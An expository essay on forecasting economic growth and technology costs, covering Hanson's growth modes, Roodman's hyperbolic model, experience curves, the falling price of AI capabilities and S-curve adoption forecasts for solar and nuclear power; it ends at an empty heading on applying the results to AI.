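The economist Robin Hanson treated the world economy itself as a succession of growth processes. Each of his modes is a pure exponential with no ceiling, and a faster mode eventually outgrows a slower one. He used estimates of world output by the economic historian Brad De Long, with changes to the prehistoric population figures, which gave him 54 data points from two million BC to 2000. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, first added the exponentials together and needed four of them for a good fit. He preferred a version with three, in which he combined an old mode x and a new mode y as

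(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is a simple sum. A larger a makes the switch between modes sharper. His estimates of a were 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest | Speed relative to the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
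| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times |

If the next mode is faster than industry by a similar factor, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". It is precise because it rests on only three ratios. Two come from transitions in the economy, and the third comes from the evolution of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled every 34 million years. The four-exponential version fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, but its next doubling time could be anything from about three weeks to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), his first announcement, in June 1998, gave a range of one month to four years. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Hanson wrote that the data only "weakly" suggest a doubling time in days.

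The timing is even less certain. If industry lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996, before Hanson wrote the paper. Using brain growth as the precedent gives 2072, and another way of counting doublings gives dates from 2067 to 2120.

Hanson also ran a hindcast with data up to 1900. The four-exponential version predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold, because it put the arrival of industry about 40 years too late. He concluded that the growth rates were more reliable than the dates, since the fit to the shorter series gave industry a doubling time of 6.4 years, almost the same as the 6.3 years from the full series. But the world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years, so that figure is itself a forecast of the doubling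 time once the slow change to industry is complete.

Growth since 2000 does not support the forecast. When two modes contribute equally, as farming and industry should have in 2020, the formula puts growth halfway between their rates. Output should therefore have been doubling about every 13 years. It took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. De Long's figures include an extra allowance for better and more varied goods, and a similar allowance would shorten the 19 years to about 16. Hanson put the doubling time at roughly 15 years when he wrote, so the economy has not sped up as forecast.

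### Roodman's hyperbola

Hanson's modes would reach infinite output in finite time if they went on for ever. Each would last a small fraction as long as the one before, and such intervals add up to a finite total. A hyperbolic model has the same property without any distinct modes. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, written at Open Philanthropy, starts from the equation

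dy/dt = s × y^(1+B)

where y is world output. The growth rate is s × y^B, so when B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by 46%, and the next doubling takes only 68% as long.

Forecasts of this kind have a poor record. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams started from the growth of coal extraction and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the hyperbolic equation to 2,000 years of population estimates, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth has instead slowed to about 1% a year. Hanson fitted a hyperbola to compare with his modes, and it reached infinity in 2004.

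Roodman improved on these attempts by adding random shocks to the equation, which let him estimate probabilities instead of a single date. When he ran the fitted model forward many times from 10,000 BC, actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. An explosion was still practically certain, with a median date of 2047 and a standard error of eight years, though other choices of data gave other dates.

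| Data | Median year of explosion |
|---|---|
| World output from 10,000 BC, ten-year steps after 1950 (preferred) | 2047 |
| World output from 1 million BC, ten-year steps after 1950 | 2041 |
| World output from 1 million BC, yearly after 1950 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, ending in 2000 | 2031 |
| De Long's series, ending in 2000 | 2022 |
| World population from 10,000 BC | 2175 |

Roodman's projected date for the explosion depends less on the doubtful ancient data than on the modern data. The figures for 10,000 BC could be wrong by 100%, and he assumed an income of $400 a year per person for that date and earlier. But when he scaled the whole series up or down in proportion to its uncertainty, the median projected date only moved to 2043 or 2050. With data up to 2000, the explosion was projected for 2031, 31 years away. With data up to 2019, it was projected for 2047, 28 years away.

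The predicted date of the explosion kept receding because growth has fallen further and further below the model's predictions since 1960. Without the random shocks, an explosion in 2047 requires growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, but the average since 2000 had been 3.7%. During the industrial revolution, by contrast, growth was well above the model's predictions.

For most of history, higher output supported more people, whose ideas raised output further. The slowdown plausibly began when richer families started having fewer children, which ended this feedback loop. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) argues that this account explains both the acceleration over 10,000 years and the steady growth in income per person in the leading economies over the last 150. If so, the hyperbola describes a process that has stopped, and it is relevant to AI only if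 AI can take the place of the additional people that higher output once supported.

Roodman did not expect infinite output. He took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than its recent history suggests, and that it might collapse instead. In a related simulation where production used up natural resources, output shot up and then fell to zero.

Some economists doubt that growth is even exponential. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts, so its percentage growth falls over time. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, fitted the more distant past with straight lines that became steeper around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Productivity is only one component of output, so these results do not directly contradict Hanson or Roodman. But Philippon's fit divides the period since 1650 into several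 stages, whereas Hanson has one long transition and Roodman has random shocks around a smooth curve.

The choice of curve makes a large difference to takeoff speed. On Roodman's curve without the shocks, growth would take about 30 years to rise from 5% to 30% a year. Output would more than quadruple in the four years before its first one-year doubling began, so the takeoff would be slow by Christiano's definition. Hanson illustrated his model with a growth mode that doubles every 2.3 weeks and first has a noticeable effect in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6% of its previous value. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the preceding two million years. Extending his figures puts the first one-year doubling of output around 2043 or 2044. That leaves no time for an earlier four-year doubling, so the takeoff would be fast. Hanson and Roodman relied on much the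 same estimates of past output, which can't rule out either kind of takeoff.

### Modis and Kurzweil

Kurzweil expects the singularity, which he describes as a fusion of human and artificial intelligence, in the mid-2040s. This is close to Roodman's median, but Kurzweil's argument covers the history of the universe. He plots milestones such as the first life, the first brains capable of abstract thought and the first human technology, and finds that they arrive at shorter and shorter intervals.

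Modis, the forecaster who regrouped the world's fuels, had used such milestones to argue the opposite. In 2002 he merged lists from several sources into 28 turning points, from the Big Bang to the internet. He assumed that all were equally important, so that shorter gaps meant faster growth in complexity, and fitted a logistic curve. The present fell near the curve's inflection point, which implied that future milestones would come increasingly far apart, so Modis rejected the singularity. Kurzweil used the same collection in his 2005 book as evidence of acceleration.

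The milestones cannot settle the argument between Modis and Kurzweil, because their curves look much alike up to the present and differ mainly after the data end. Modis's ceiling depends on the last few gaps between milestones, and those depend on which recent events he counted. Kurzweil's argument has a selection problem, because people remember more of the recent past. A list of great events drawn up in almost any century would show them crowding towards the present, and a scholar in 1500 could have concluded from such a list that history was about to reach its climax.

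Events since 2002 are just as open to interpretation. Modis's last gap was about half a century, from the cluster of discoveries that included the transistor and the structure of DNA to the one that included the internet. If the AI of the 2020s counts as the next milestone, it came less than thirty years later, and the gaps have not yet begun to lengthen. Whether it counts depends on how much AI ends up changing the world, which the curve was supposed to predict.

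## Cost records of many industries

Unit costs are easier to measure than historical milestones, and researchers have collected yearly figures for dozens of products, from milk to transistors. They have used these records to test how well simple formulas predict costs and how quickly forecast errors grow. The records also show how unusual the fall in AI prices is.

### Wright's law and Moore's law

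Forecasters also call the experience curve Wright's law, after Theodore Wright, who published a study of aircraft costs in 1936. The law gives unit cost as c = c₀ x^(−b), where x is cumulative production and c₀ is the cost of the first unit. The learning rate, 1 − 2^(−b), is the fraction by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates b at 0.38 for solar panels, using about four decades of prices. Since 2^(−0.38) is 0.77, the learning rate is 23%. At that rate, a panel that costs $100 now would cost $77 after one doubling of cumulative production, $59 after two and $7 after ten.

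To turn doublings into dates, suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially, so that x = A e^(gt). Substituting this into Wright's law gives

c = c₀ A^(−b) e^(−bgt)

The cost now falls exponentially with time, at the rate

m = bg

A steady yearly fall of this kind is a generalised form of Moore's law, which originally described the number of transistors on a chip. For solar panels, g was 0.318 per year, so cumulative production doubled every 2.2 years. Multiplying g by 0.38 gives 0.121, or a fall of about 11% a year. Lafond and colleagues measured the same rate directly from the prices.

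Devendra Sahal pointed out this equivalence in 1979. It means that while production grows steadily, researchers can't tell from cost data whether production or the passage of time is lowering the cost. The two laws' predictions differ only when growth changes. If growth in solar production halved, Wright's law would predict that prices fall 6% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 11%.

Irregular production would help to tell the laws apart, but summing output over the years smooths out most of the irregularity. In Lafond and colleagues' aluminium data, the standard deviation of yearly growth was about 26 percentage points for output but only 4 for cumulative output.

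Wright studied only improvements in manufacturing a fixed design, as *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes. The Ford Model T is a similar case, and *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) reports that its costs followed Wright's law quite well. The law is now applied more broadly, and most later studies cover technologies whose designs change, as does any study of AI.

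### A hindcast of 62 technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas for predicting costs, using data on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. The record for each technology covered between 10 and 39 years of costs and production. All six predict the logarithm of the unit cost, but from different quantities.

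| Formula | What the logarithm of cost depends on |
|---|---|
| Moore | Time |
| Wright | Log of cumulative production |
| Lagged Wright | Log of cumulative production up to the previous year |
| Goddard | Log of the current year's production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Logs of the current year's production and of all earlier production |
| Nordhaus | Time and log of cumulative production |

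In Goddard's formula, cost depends only on an industry's current annual output, so falling costs are explained by economies of scale. The last two formulas combine earlier ones and have an extra parameter.

For each technology and every possible starting year, Nagy and colleagues fitted each formula to only the earlier data and forecast the cost in every later year. They measured each error as the difference between the logarithms of the actual and forecast costs, so a forecast of twice the true cost counted as badly as one of half. They then fitted a statistical model to the square roots of the sizes of all 37,745 errors, because these grew roughly in a straight line with the number of years ahead.

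Nordhaus's formula fitted past data well but was dropped from the comparison because its forecasting errors were so large and erratic. The other five formulas were hard to tell apart, with root errors that started between 0.16 and 0.19 and grew by 0.024 to 0.028 a year. A typical forecast was therefore wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty.

Wright's law performed best, and Moore's law was nearly as good. Goddard's formula did worse over short periods, which suggests that cumulative production carries some information beyond economies of scale. The formula of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen did worse over long periods, probably because of its extra parameter. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between formulas, so a forecaster gains much more from picking a predictable technology than from choosing the best formula.

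When Lafond and colleagues compared Wright's law with Moore's on 51 technologies, Wright's did only slightly better, even though they had supplied it with the actual later production. A real forecaster would have to predict production as well, so even this small lead overstates the practical value of Wright's law.

The test also provides little evidence about what would happen if production suddenly took off. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that their database has too few cases in which production did not grow exponentially to separate the two laws. They suspect that Moore's law would do worse over longer periods, because information technology has improved faster than exponentially over many decades.

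### How forecast errors grow

A single predicted cost is of limited use without a range around it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, obtained one by treating cost as a random walk with drift. If yₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year t, then

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for an improving technology, and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks accumulate in a random walk because each year starts from where the last one ended, whereas in an ordinary trend line a bad year has no effect on the next.

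To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond averaged the last m yearly changes and extended that average from the latest cost. The variance of the error is then

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from future shocks, and the term τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift. The two are equal when the forecast horizon τ is as long as the data record m, and at longer horizons the drift term is larger.

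If K is 0.15, the value for solar panels, a 20-year forecast from five yearly changes has a standard deviation of 1.5, or a factor of 4.5 in either direction. With 33 yearly changes, the factor falls to 2.3.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, making more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years, each from only six years of data. The errors grew with the horizon much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, and once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model matched the errors. At the longest horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

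They then applied the corrected model to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013 and had been getting about 10% cheaper each year. The model gave a median price of 15 cents per watt in 2030, with a 95% range from about 2 cents to $1.18, and about a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. Even with 33 yearly changes as data, the upper end of the range is about sixty times the lower.

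### Fast and slow industries

Farmer and Lafond's full collection of 66 technologies shows how much average rates of improvement vary.

| Product | Average change in cost per year | Years for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −57% | 0.8 |
| Hard disks | −44% | 1.2 |
| Transistors | −39% | 1.4 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | −36% | 1.5 |
| Solar panels | −10% | 7 |
| Polystyrene | −6% | 12 |
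| Beer (Japan) | −3% | 23 |
| Milk (US) | −2% | 35 |
| Crude oil | +1% | – |
| Nuclear electricity | +14% | – |

The cost of most of the chemicals fell by between 1% and 12% a year. No product in the collection got cheaper by more than about 12% a year except DNA sequencing and electronic hardware, which includes laser diodes and computer parts.

How quickly a product's cost falls depends on the growth of its cumulative production as well as its learning rate. Lafond and colleagues' estimate for milk corresponds to a learning rate of 83%, one of the highest in their data, but milk production grew so slowly that cumulative production would take about a century to double. Laser diodes had a learning rate of only 17%, but they became about 25% cheaper each year because cumulative production doubled every ten months.

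Technologies whose costs fell faster were also less predictable. Across the 53 improving technologies, the yearly shock K rose almost in proportion to the rate of improvement. DNA sequencing costs fell fastest on average, and their decline was also one of the most erratic.

### The price of AI

The most useful AI price for this comparison is the cost of reaching a fixed score on a fixed test. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated this cost by multiplying the number of tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes) that each model used on a test by the lowest price on offer. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025, and the tests covered graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software repairs. Among the models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each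 year, halving every four to five months.

On average, this is about two to three times as fast as DNA sequencing, measured by the logarithm of cost. A speed limit based on the older industries would therefore have been too low for AI. But a rapid fall in cost over nineteen months is less remarkable than one sustained for a decade. The yearly change in DNA sequencing costs varied so much that a year one standard deviation better than average would also have cut them more than fivefold.

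Prices also fell unevenly. On the science questions, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. The software figure is based on just 19 models.

List prices per token fell more slowly. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimated that they halved every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, with no clear trend for the most expensive. These estimates are weak evidence. Du sorted models into tiers by price, so a model that became much cheaper would leave its tier, and the fitted curves explain less than a third of the variation in any tier. The estimates also don't account for quality. From GPT-3 in June 2020 to Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, the price per token fell 600-fold, or nearly fourfold a year, while the models improved greatly.

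Prices include profit margins as well as costs. In early 2025 DeepSeek offered its R1 reasoning model at $0.55 per million input tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Du sees this gap as a sign of market power, though the two companies may also have had different costs. Gundlach and colleagues reduced the problem by separately analysing open-weight models, which face stronger competition because any provider can run them. After they removed the effect of cheaper hardware, the remaining fall in price was about threefold a year. They attribute it to better algorithms in a broad sense, including better training data.

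Hardware contributes much less. Its price-performance improves about 1.3-fold a year, according to figures collected in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). Transistors improved faster in Farmer and Lafond's data, by about 1.6-fold a year, so the unusual speed of AI comes mainly from software.

Estimates of the gain in algorithmic efficiency, meaning the reduction in computation needed for the same result, differ widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. The older annual estimates in Tadepalli's comparison are 2.7-fold for training language models between 2012 and 2023 and 2.5-fold for image recognition. One study in the comparison retrained older designs with and without particular innovations and found that most of the gain came from changes whose benefit grows with the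 amount of computation. The gain that did not depend on scale was only about 9% a year. If that is right, slower growth in computing power would also slow measured efficiency gains, and extending the efficiency trend on its own would miss this.

Farmer and Lafond's formula implies that a forecast based on nineteen months of prices is very uncertain. Data from their industries suggest a K of about 1.2 for a technology whose cost falls fivefold a year, although none of those industries improved that fast on average. Three more years at that rate would cut the cost of a given score 125-fold. The range within one standard deviation of that forecast is a threefold to nearly 5,000-fold fall, even before correcting for runs of good and bad years.

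### What AI has produced

These AI trends all relate cost or efficiency to time, so none of them is an experience curve. To turn one into an experience curve, a forecaster has to choose what to count as production.

Hardware is the easiest case because factories make chips in countable numbers. Lafond and colleagues estimate a learning rate of 45% for transistors. For the price of a test score, the total number of tokens that models have produced is a natural measure of experience, but a weak one. Companies do learn from serving customers, but much of the fall in price comes from new models. A company can also copy a trained model at almost no cost, so the number of copies is a weak measure of how much it has learned.

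Total training computation and total research effort are more plausible measures, but they give different curves. Tadepalli uses a growth rate of 4.5-fold a year for the computation used to train the largest models. If the cumulative total grows at the same rate while a price falls fivefold a year, b is ln(5)/ln(4.5), or 1.07, and the learning rate is 52%. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, and using that as the measure of research effort gives a b of about 1.9 and a learning rate of 73% for the same fall in price. Both curves fit the same price record, but they give different forecasts for what would happen if companies kept hiring and stopped buying more computing power.

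For algorithmic efficiency, research effort is the obvious measure of experience, because there are no units of production to count. Tadepalli's estimate is in effect an experience curve based on research effort. He divides the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92, by that of research staff, 0.86, to get 1.07. This is Sahal's formula, b = m/g, with research in place of production. Each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, but the 95% interval for b runs from 0.45 to 2.52, which corresponds to learning rates from 27% to 83%. The value of b matters especially if AI does the research itself.

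### Causes, failures and new abilities

In an experience curve, falling costs may be raising output rather than the other way round. Suppose cost falls 10% a year for reasons unrelated to production, and every 1% cut in price raises sales by 2%. Output then grows by about 20% a year. A plot of cost against cumulative output will show a neat experience curve with b of about 0.5 and a learning rate of 29%, even though the industry has learned nothing from production and a subsidy that doubled output would not lower cost.

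Lafond and colleagues mention this problem but leave it out of their model. They cite Funk and Magee, who found large improvements in technologies with hardly any accumulated production, which is evidence against production being the only cause. They also cite Sinclair and colleagues' suggestion that past production leads firms to expect higher sales, and so to spend more on research. This seems to describe AI companies well. Cheaper AI also increases use, so lower costs probably raise production too, and the overall correlation can't show how large each effect is.

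The choice of technologies makes progress look faster and more reliable than it is. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of continuous data, which excludes products that failed early. Lafond and colleagues point out that their records come from published experience curves rather than a representative sample. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear electricity, because the fall in cost was not statistically significant. They used the full records to choose which to drop, so a forecaster at the time could not have made the same selection. Expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. The error ranges therefore apply to technologies that go on improving, and the chance that a new technology won't go on improving has to be estimated from other evidence.

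The most serious limitation of price records for modelling takeoff speed is that they start only when somebody can buy the product. A test score has no price until a model achieves it. Gundlach and colleagues found that while the price of a given score fell, the cost of running the best models on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. On the science questions, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending per test. The price of existing abilities can therefore move in the opposite direction to the cost of the newest ones.

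The price trend gives an idea of how long an ability will stay expensive once it exists, but not of when it will first appear. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run a version of its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. If the price of that performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, it would be between $4 and $28 after 2.9 years, the median length of Davidson's simulated takeoff. At those rates, high running costs would delay the use of a new ability by a few years at most.

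## Forecasting from the early part of an S-curve

A new ability may become cheap within a few years, but its price does not show how many people will eventually use it. A forecaster who fits an S-curve to early adoption has to estimate that number, the curve's ceiling, from the data. In his Oxford thesis, Wagenvoort examines how inaccurate such estimates are and how wide a forecast's range must be to reflect the uncertainty. He mainly applies this to solar power, which has grown for decades with no clear sign of levelling off.

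### What the early data reveal

Write E(t) for the exponential that a quantity N on a logistic curve would have followed without its ceiling. The logistic formula then gives

N(t) / E(t) = 1 − N(t)/L

A technology at 5% of its ceiling L is 5% below the exponential, and one at 30% is 30% below it.

Suppose a product has one million users. With a ceiling of 20 million, that number is 5% below the exponential, and with a ceiling of 40 million it is 2.5% below. To distinguish the two ceilings, a forecaster has to detect a gap of about 2.5% in figures that may scatter by 10% from year to year, while estimating the exponential from the same figures. The growth rate is much easier to estimate because it sets the slope of the whole record, while the ceiling only slightly bends the end.

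### Simulated forecasts

Wagenvoort measured the errors on artificial data, where he knew the true ceiling. He generated logistic curves with a growth rate of 0.3 per year, added noise of about 10%, and kept 50 yearly observations up to a chosen stage of the curve. He generated 10,000 such series for each stage and fitted a curve to every one.

His first method was to try different ceilings and choose the one that brought the data closest to a straight line on Fisher and Pry's logit scale. When the data ended at 5% of the true ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was about 40% of its true value, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 20% to 55%. The typical fit also put the inflection point seven years after the last observation, when the true gap was ten years. Forecasts from these fits followed the true curve until it reached about 20% of its ceiling, then fell below it. The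 bias lasted until the data covered 30% to 40% of the curve. But the median estimate of the growth rate stayed within 5% of the true value at every stage.

A more common method, non-linear least squares, fits the curve to the raw numbers. At the same early stage, its median estimate was 70% of the true ceiling, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from 20% of the ceiling to 20 times the ceiling. A few enormous estimates made the average much too high. Wagenvoort thinks this explains why Baumgartner and colleagues got such different forecasts when they fitted curves to different stretches of the solar record.

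The marketing researchers Van den Bulte and Lilien had already documented bias in estimates made from short adoption records. During the COVID-19 pandemic, simple S-curve models underestimated deaths, though more elaborate ones did better. Wagenvoort also suggests that this bias provides a partly statistical explanation for Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's short-run effects and underestimate its long-run effects.

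He concludes that the bias comes from the geometry of S-curves, regardless of the noise or fitting method, but one of his own tests casts doubt on this. When he multiplied the curve by random noise and fitted the logarithms, 10% noise left the ceiling estimates almost unbiased, and he had to raise it to 25% to reproduce the bias. Early in a curve, this noise is nearly identical to the noise in his original test, so at least part of the original bias must come from the fitting method. With very noisy data and only 20 observations, the median ceiling estimate was too high. Ceiling estimates from early data are therefore unreliable, but not always too low.

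### Correcting the ceiling

Wagenvoort's correction, a parametric bootstrap, relies on the growth rate and the noise, both of which can be estimated fairly well from early data.

1. Fit a logistic curve to the real data and note the estimated ceiling, growth rate, inflection point and noise.
2. Generate many artificial series with that growth rate and noise but a known ceiling. End them at different stages of the curve.
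3. Fit each artificial series in the same way. For each stage, work out the average ratio of the estimated ceiling to the true one, and the average distance from the last observation to the estimated inflection point.
4. Find the stage at which that distance matches the real fit. Divide the real estimate of the ceiling by the ratio for that stage.
5. Keep the corrected ceiling fixed and estimate the growth rate and inflection point again.

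If the first fit gives a ceiling of 400 units, and fits to the artificial series at the matching stage give ceilings that are 40% of the true ones, the corrected ceiling is 1,000 units.

The correction removed most of the bias in the simulations with 10% noise. With 5% of the curve visible, the median corrected ceiling was close to the true one, and the middle half of the estimates ran from about 60% to 125% of it. With 20% noise, the median was only 30% to 80% of the true ceiling when the data covered 1% to 5% of the curve. The forecaster must also know what kind of noise the data contain, which is easy in a simulation but not with real records.

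The correction projects that solar capacity will grow from 1,852 gigawatts in 2024 to about 9,000 in 2030. For electric cars, it projects a rise from about 20% of new sales to about 70%. Wagenvoort presents both as illustrations. The noise in the solar record is about five times the level at which the correction worked well, and the record for electric cars has only 15 observations. The solar projection also implies growth of 30% a year, roughly the current rate, so the correction adds little to a plain exponential up to 2030.

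### 120 completed curves

In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) collected the histories of mature technologies to learn how adoption curves usually behave, then used what they learned to forecast the adoption of younger technologies. They started with 1,362 series, cut off any years of decline after each series' peak, and then applied a set of filters.

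| Requirement | Series removed | Series left |
|---|---|---|
| At least ten observations | 404 | 958 |
| Growth to at least 80% of the estimated ceiling | 290 | 668 |
| At least five observations below 35% of the ceiling | 211 | 457 |
| Only one series per technology | 302 | 155 |
| Usable data and a clear levelling-off | 34 | 121 |
| No near-duplicate of another series | 1 | 120 |

The researchers dropped satellite launches, high-speed rail, carbon capture and lithium-ion batteries because they saw no sign of a ceiling. They also dropped cheques and hospital beds because the numbers jumped suddenly. The series they kept include canals, flush toilets, nuclear weapons, Japanese beer and the monasteries of twelfth-century Europe. Of the 120 series, 42 are shares and the rest are absolute amounts. Almost all of them record how much of something people used or produced. The speed of ships' engines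 is one of the few measures of performance.

The collection also includes nuclear power, because its share of world energy levelled off at a few per cent. In this dataset, a ceiling is the level at which growth stopped, for whatever reason.

When the researchers rescaled each series by its own ceiling, growth rate and date, a single curve explained 93% of the variation. They call the shape "remarkably universal". But they had already excluded technologies that had not levelled off, and rescaling removes differences in how high and how fast the curves rise, which matter most to a forecaster. Restoring the series dropped in the last two steps barely changed the results, but those series had also passed the 80% test. Tankwa (2026) argues in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* that S-curves are empirical regularities rather than causal mechanisms or universal laws, and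 warns that using them carelessly can make a politically contested process look inevitable.

### An asymmetric curve

The curve that Wagenvoort and colleagues used is called the Bertalanffy-Richards curve. It adds a parameter β to the logistic equation, so that the two halves of the rise no longer have to mirror each other. With Y as the level of adoption,

dY/dt = kY[1 − (Y/L)^β]

and the solution is

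Y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−βk(t − t₀)))^(1/β)

Setting β to 1 gives the logistic curve. The inflection point lies at a fraction (1 + β)^(−1/β) of the ceiling, which is 50% for the logistic curve and about 46.5% for β = 2/3, the value the researchers chose. The logistic curve has its inflection point at t₀, but with β = 2/3 it comes about 0.6/k later.

With β at 2/3, growth slows earlier and more gradually than on a logistic curve. At 10% of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by 22%, compared with 10% on the logistic. The takeover time is about 5.9/k instead of 4.4/k, so the same early growth rate implies a transition a third longer. The slowest technology in the collection initially grew about 4% a year, which corresponds to a takeover time of nearly 150 years.

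The main asymmetric alternative to the logistic curve is the Gompertz curve, which dates from 1825. Its inflection point is at 37% of the ceiling, and it has no exponential phase because its proportional growth rate falls from the start.

The evidence for β = 2/3 is weaker than the claim of a universal shape suggests. Separate fits to the 120 series gave a median β of 1.28, and just over half of the technologies seemed to grow fastest after the halfway point. But these estimates are very noisy, and fits to simulated series with a true β of 2/3 were also widely scattered, so a short record can't determine β for one technology. Three tests on the whole collection favoured different values: 1.28, about 0.35 and 2/3. Wagenvoort calls 2/3 a "pragmatic compromise". The case for the curve therefore depends mainly on how well it forecasts.

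### Hindcasts

The researchers began with the same broad assumptions about the ceiling, growth rate and noise for each technology. For example, they took the most likely ceiling to be 36 times the latest level, but allowed for much lower and higher ones. They updated these assumptions with the data up to a cut-off point and produced a probability distribution for each later year. The table gives their average errors as factors, so 2.5 means a typical median forecast was 2.5 times too high or too low.

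| Share of the ceiling at the cut-off | Bertalanffy-Richards | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

According to the abstract, forecasts are typically accurate to within a factor of two even from the 5% stage. The detailed results are somewhat worse, with a typical error of a factor of 2.8 for the date when a technology reached half its ceiling. That is still good, since some of these forecasts extended many decades ahead.

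The Gompertz curve did best in three of the four rows, but from the 5% stage its median forecasts were typically only about half the actual outcome, and its ranges were far too narrow. The Bertalanffy-Richards forecasts had almost no overall bias at that stage.

A forecast range is well calibrated if outcomes fall inside it as often as the forecaster claims. At first, too many outcomes landed near or above the top of the Bertalanffy-Richards ranges. One reason is that the growth rate was harder to estimate than in the simulations. From the first 5% of the curve, the median estimate was about 25% lower than the estimate from the full record. Widening the ranges, mostly upwards, reduced the largest gap between predicted and actual frequencies from 30 percentage points to 14 for forecasts from the 5% stage.

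The widening of the forecast ranges was set using the same 120 technologies, but leaving out one technology at a time hardly changed the result. The logistic curve needed more widening than the other curve and was then slightly better calibrated at most stages. Choosing between the two curves matters less than allowing for enough uncertainty.

### Solar and nuclear power

The International Energy Agency (IEA) has repeatedly underestimated solar power in its yearly outlooks. In each edition, it expected yearly installations to level off or even fall, but they kept growing. A.E. Hoekstra has documented this pattern, and Astral Codex Ten describes it. Wagenvoort attributes such errors partly to the ceiling bias, but this can't explain much of the IEA's record, because the agency bases its outlooks on a detailed model of the energy system, not on S-curves fitted to past installations.

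Solar panels supplied about 1.9 petawatt-hours (PWh, or trillion kilowatt-hours) of the 31 PWh of electricity the world generated in 2024. For 2050, the thesis gives a median forecast of about 80 PWh, with a 90% range from 13 to 470. The median is close to the world's current consumption of useful energy, which is the energy left after conversion losses. It is also about ten times the 7.7 PWh in a typical scenario from the latest Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assessment. In their newer working paper, Wagenvoort and colleagues put the median at about 85 PWh and the range at 18 to 290.

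In the thesis version, the top of the range is 36 times the bottom. Solar growth is still so close to exponential that the technology could be at 0.3% to 14% of its ceiling. Growth in wind power has begun to slow, and wind is probably at 12% to 63% of its ceiling. The forecast range for wind in 2050 is only 4 to 17 PWh, with a median of about 5.

The researchers let the solar ceiling take any value, even one far above world energy demand. If useful energy kept growing at 2% a year, the long-run rate for energy use, it would reach about 134 PWh in 2050, less than a third of a solar output of 470 PWh. A forecaster who modelled solar power's share of all energy could rule out much of the upper range, unless very cheap power greatly increased demand.

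The method has done reasonably well on solar power so far. With data up to 2010, its 95% range contained every later value up to 2024. However, the actual values lay in the upper part of the range, and the last was only just inside it.

Nuclear power grew at about 30% a year during its rapid expansion, much like solar power now. When Wagenvoort applied the same method to data up to 1974, the median forecast for 2024 was about 11,000 terawatt-hours, more than four times the actual 2,500, which was within the 95% range but near the bottom. With data up to 1984, after the accident at Three Mile Island, the slowdown was visible and the forecast was much better.

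Wagenvoort blames the early failure on accidents and the regulations that followed, which nobody could have predicted from a curve fitted in 1974. Farmer and Lafond's records also show that solar panels became cheaper while nuclear electricity became more expensive. That is a reason to expect solar power to get further than nuclear power, but the S-curve model does not include costs.

### Applying the results to AI

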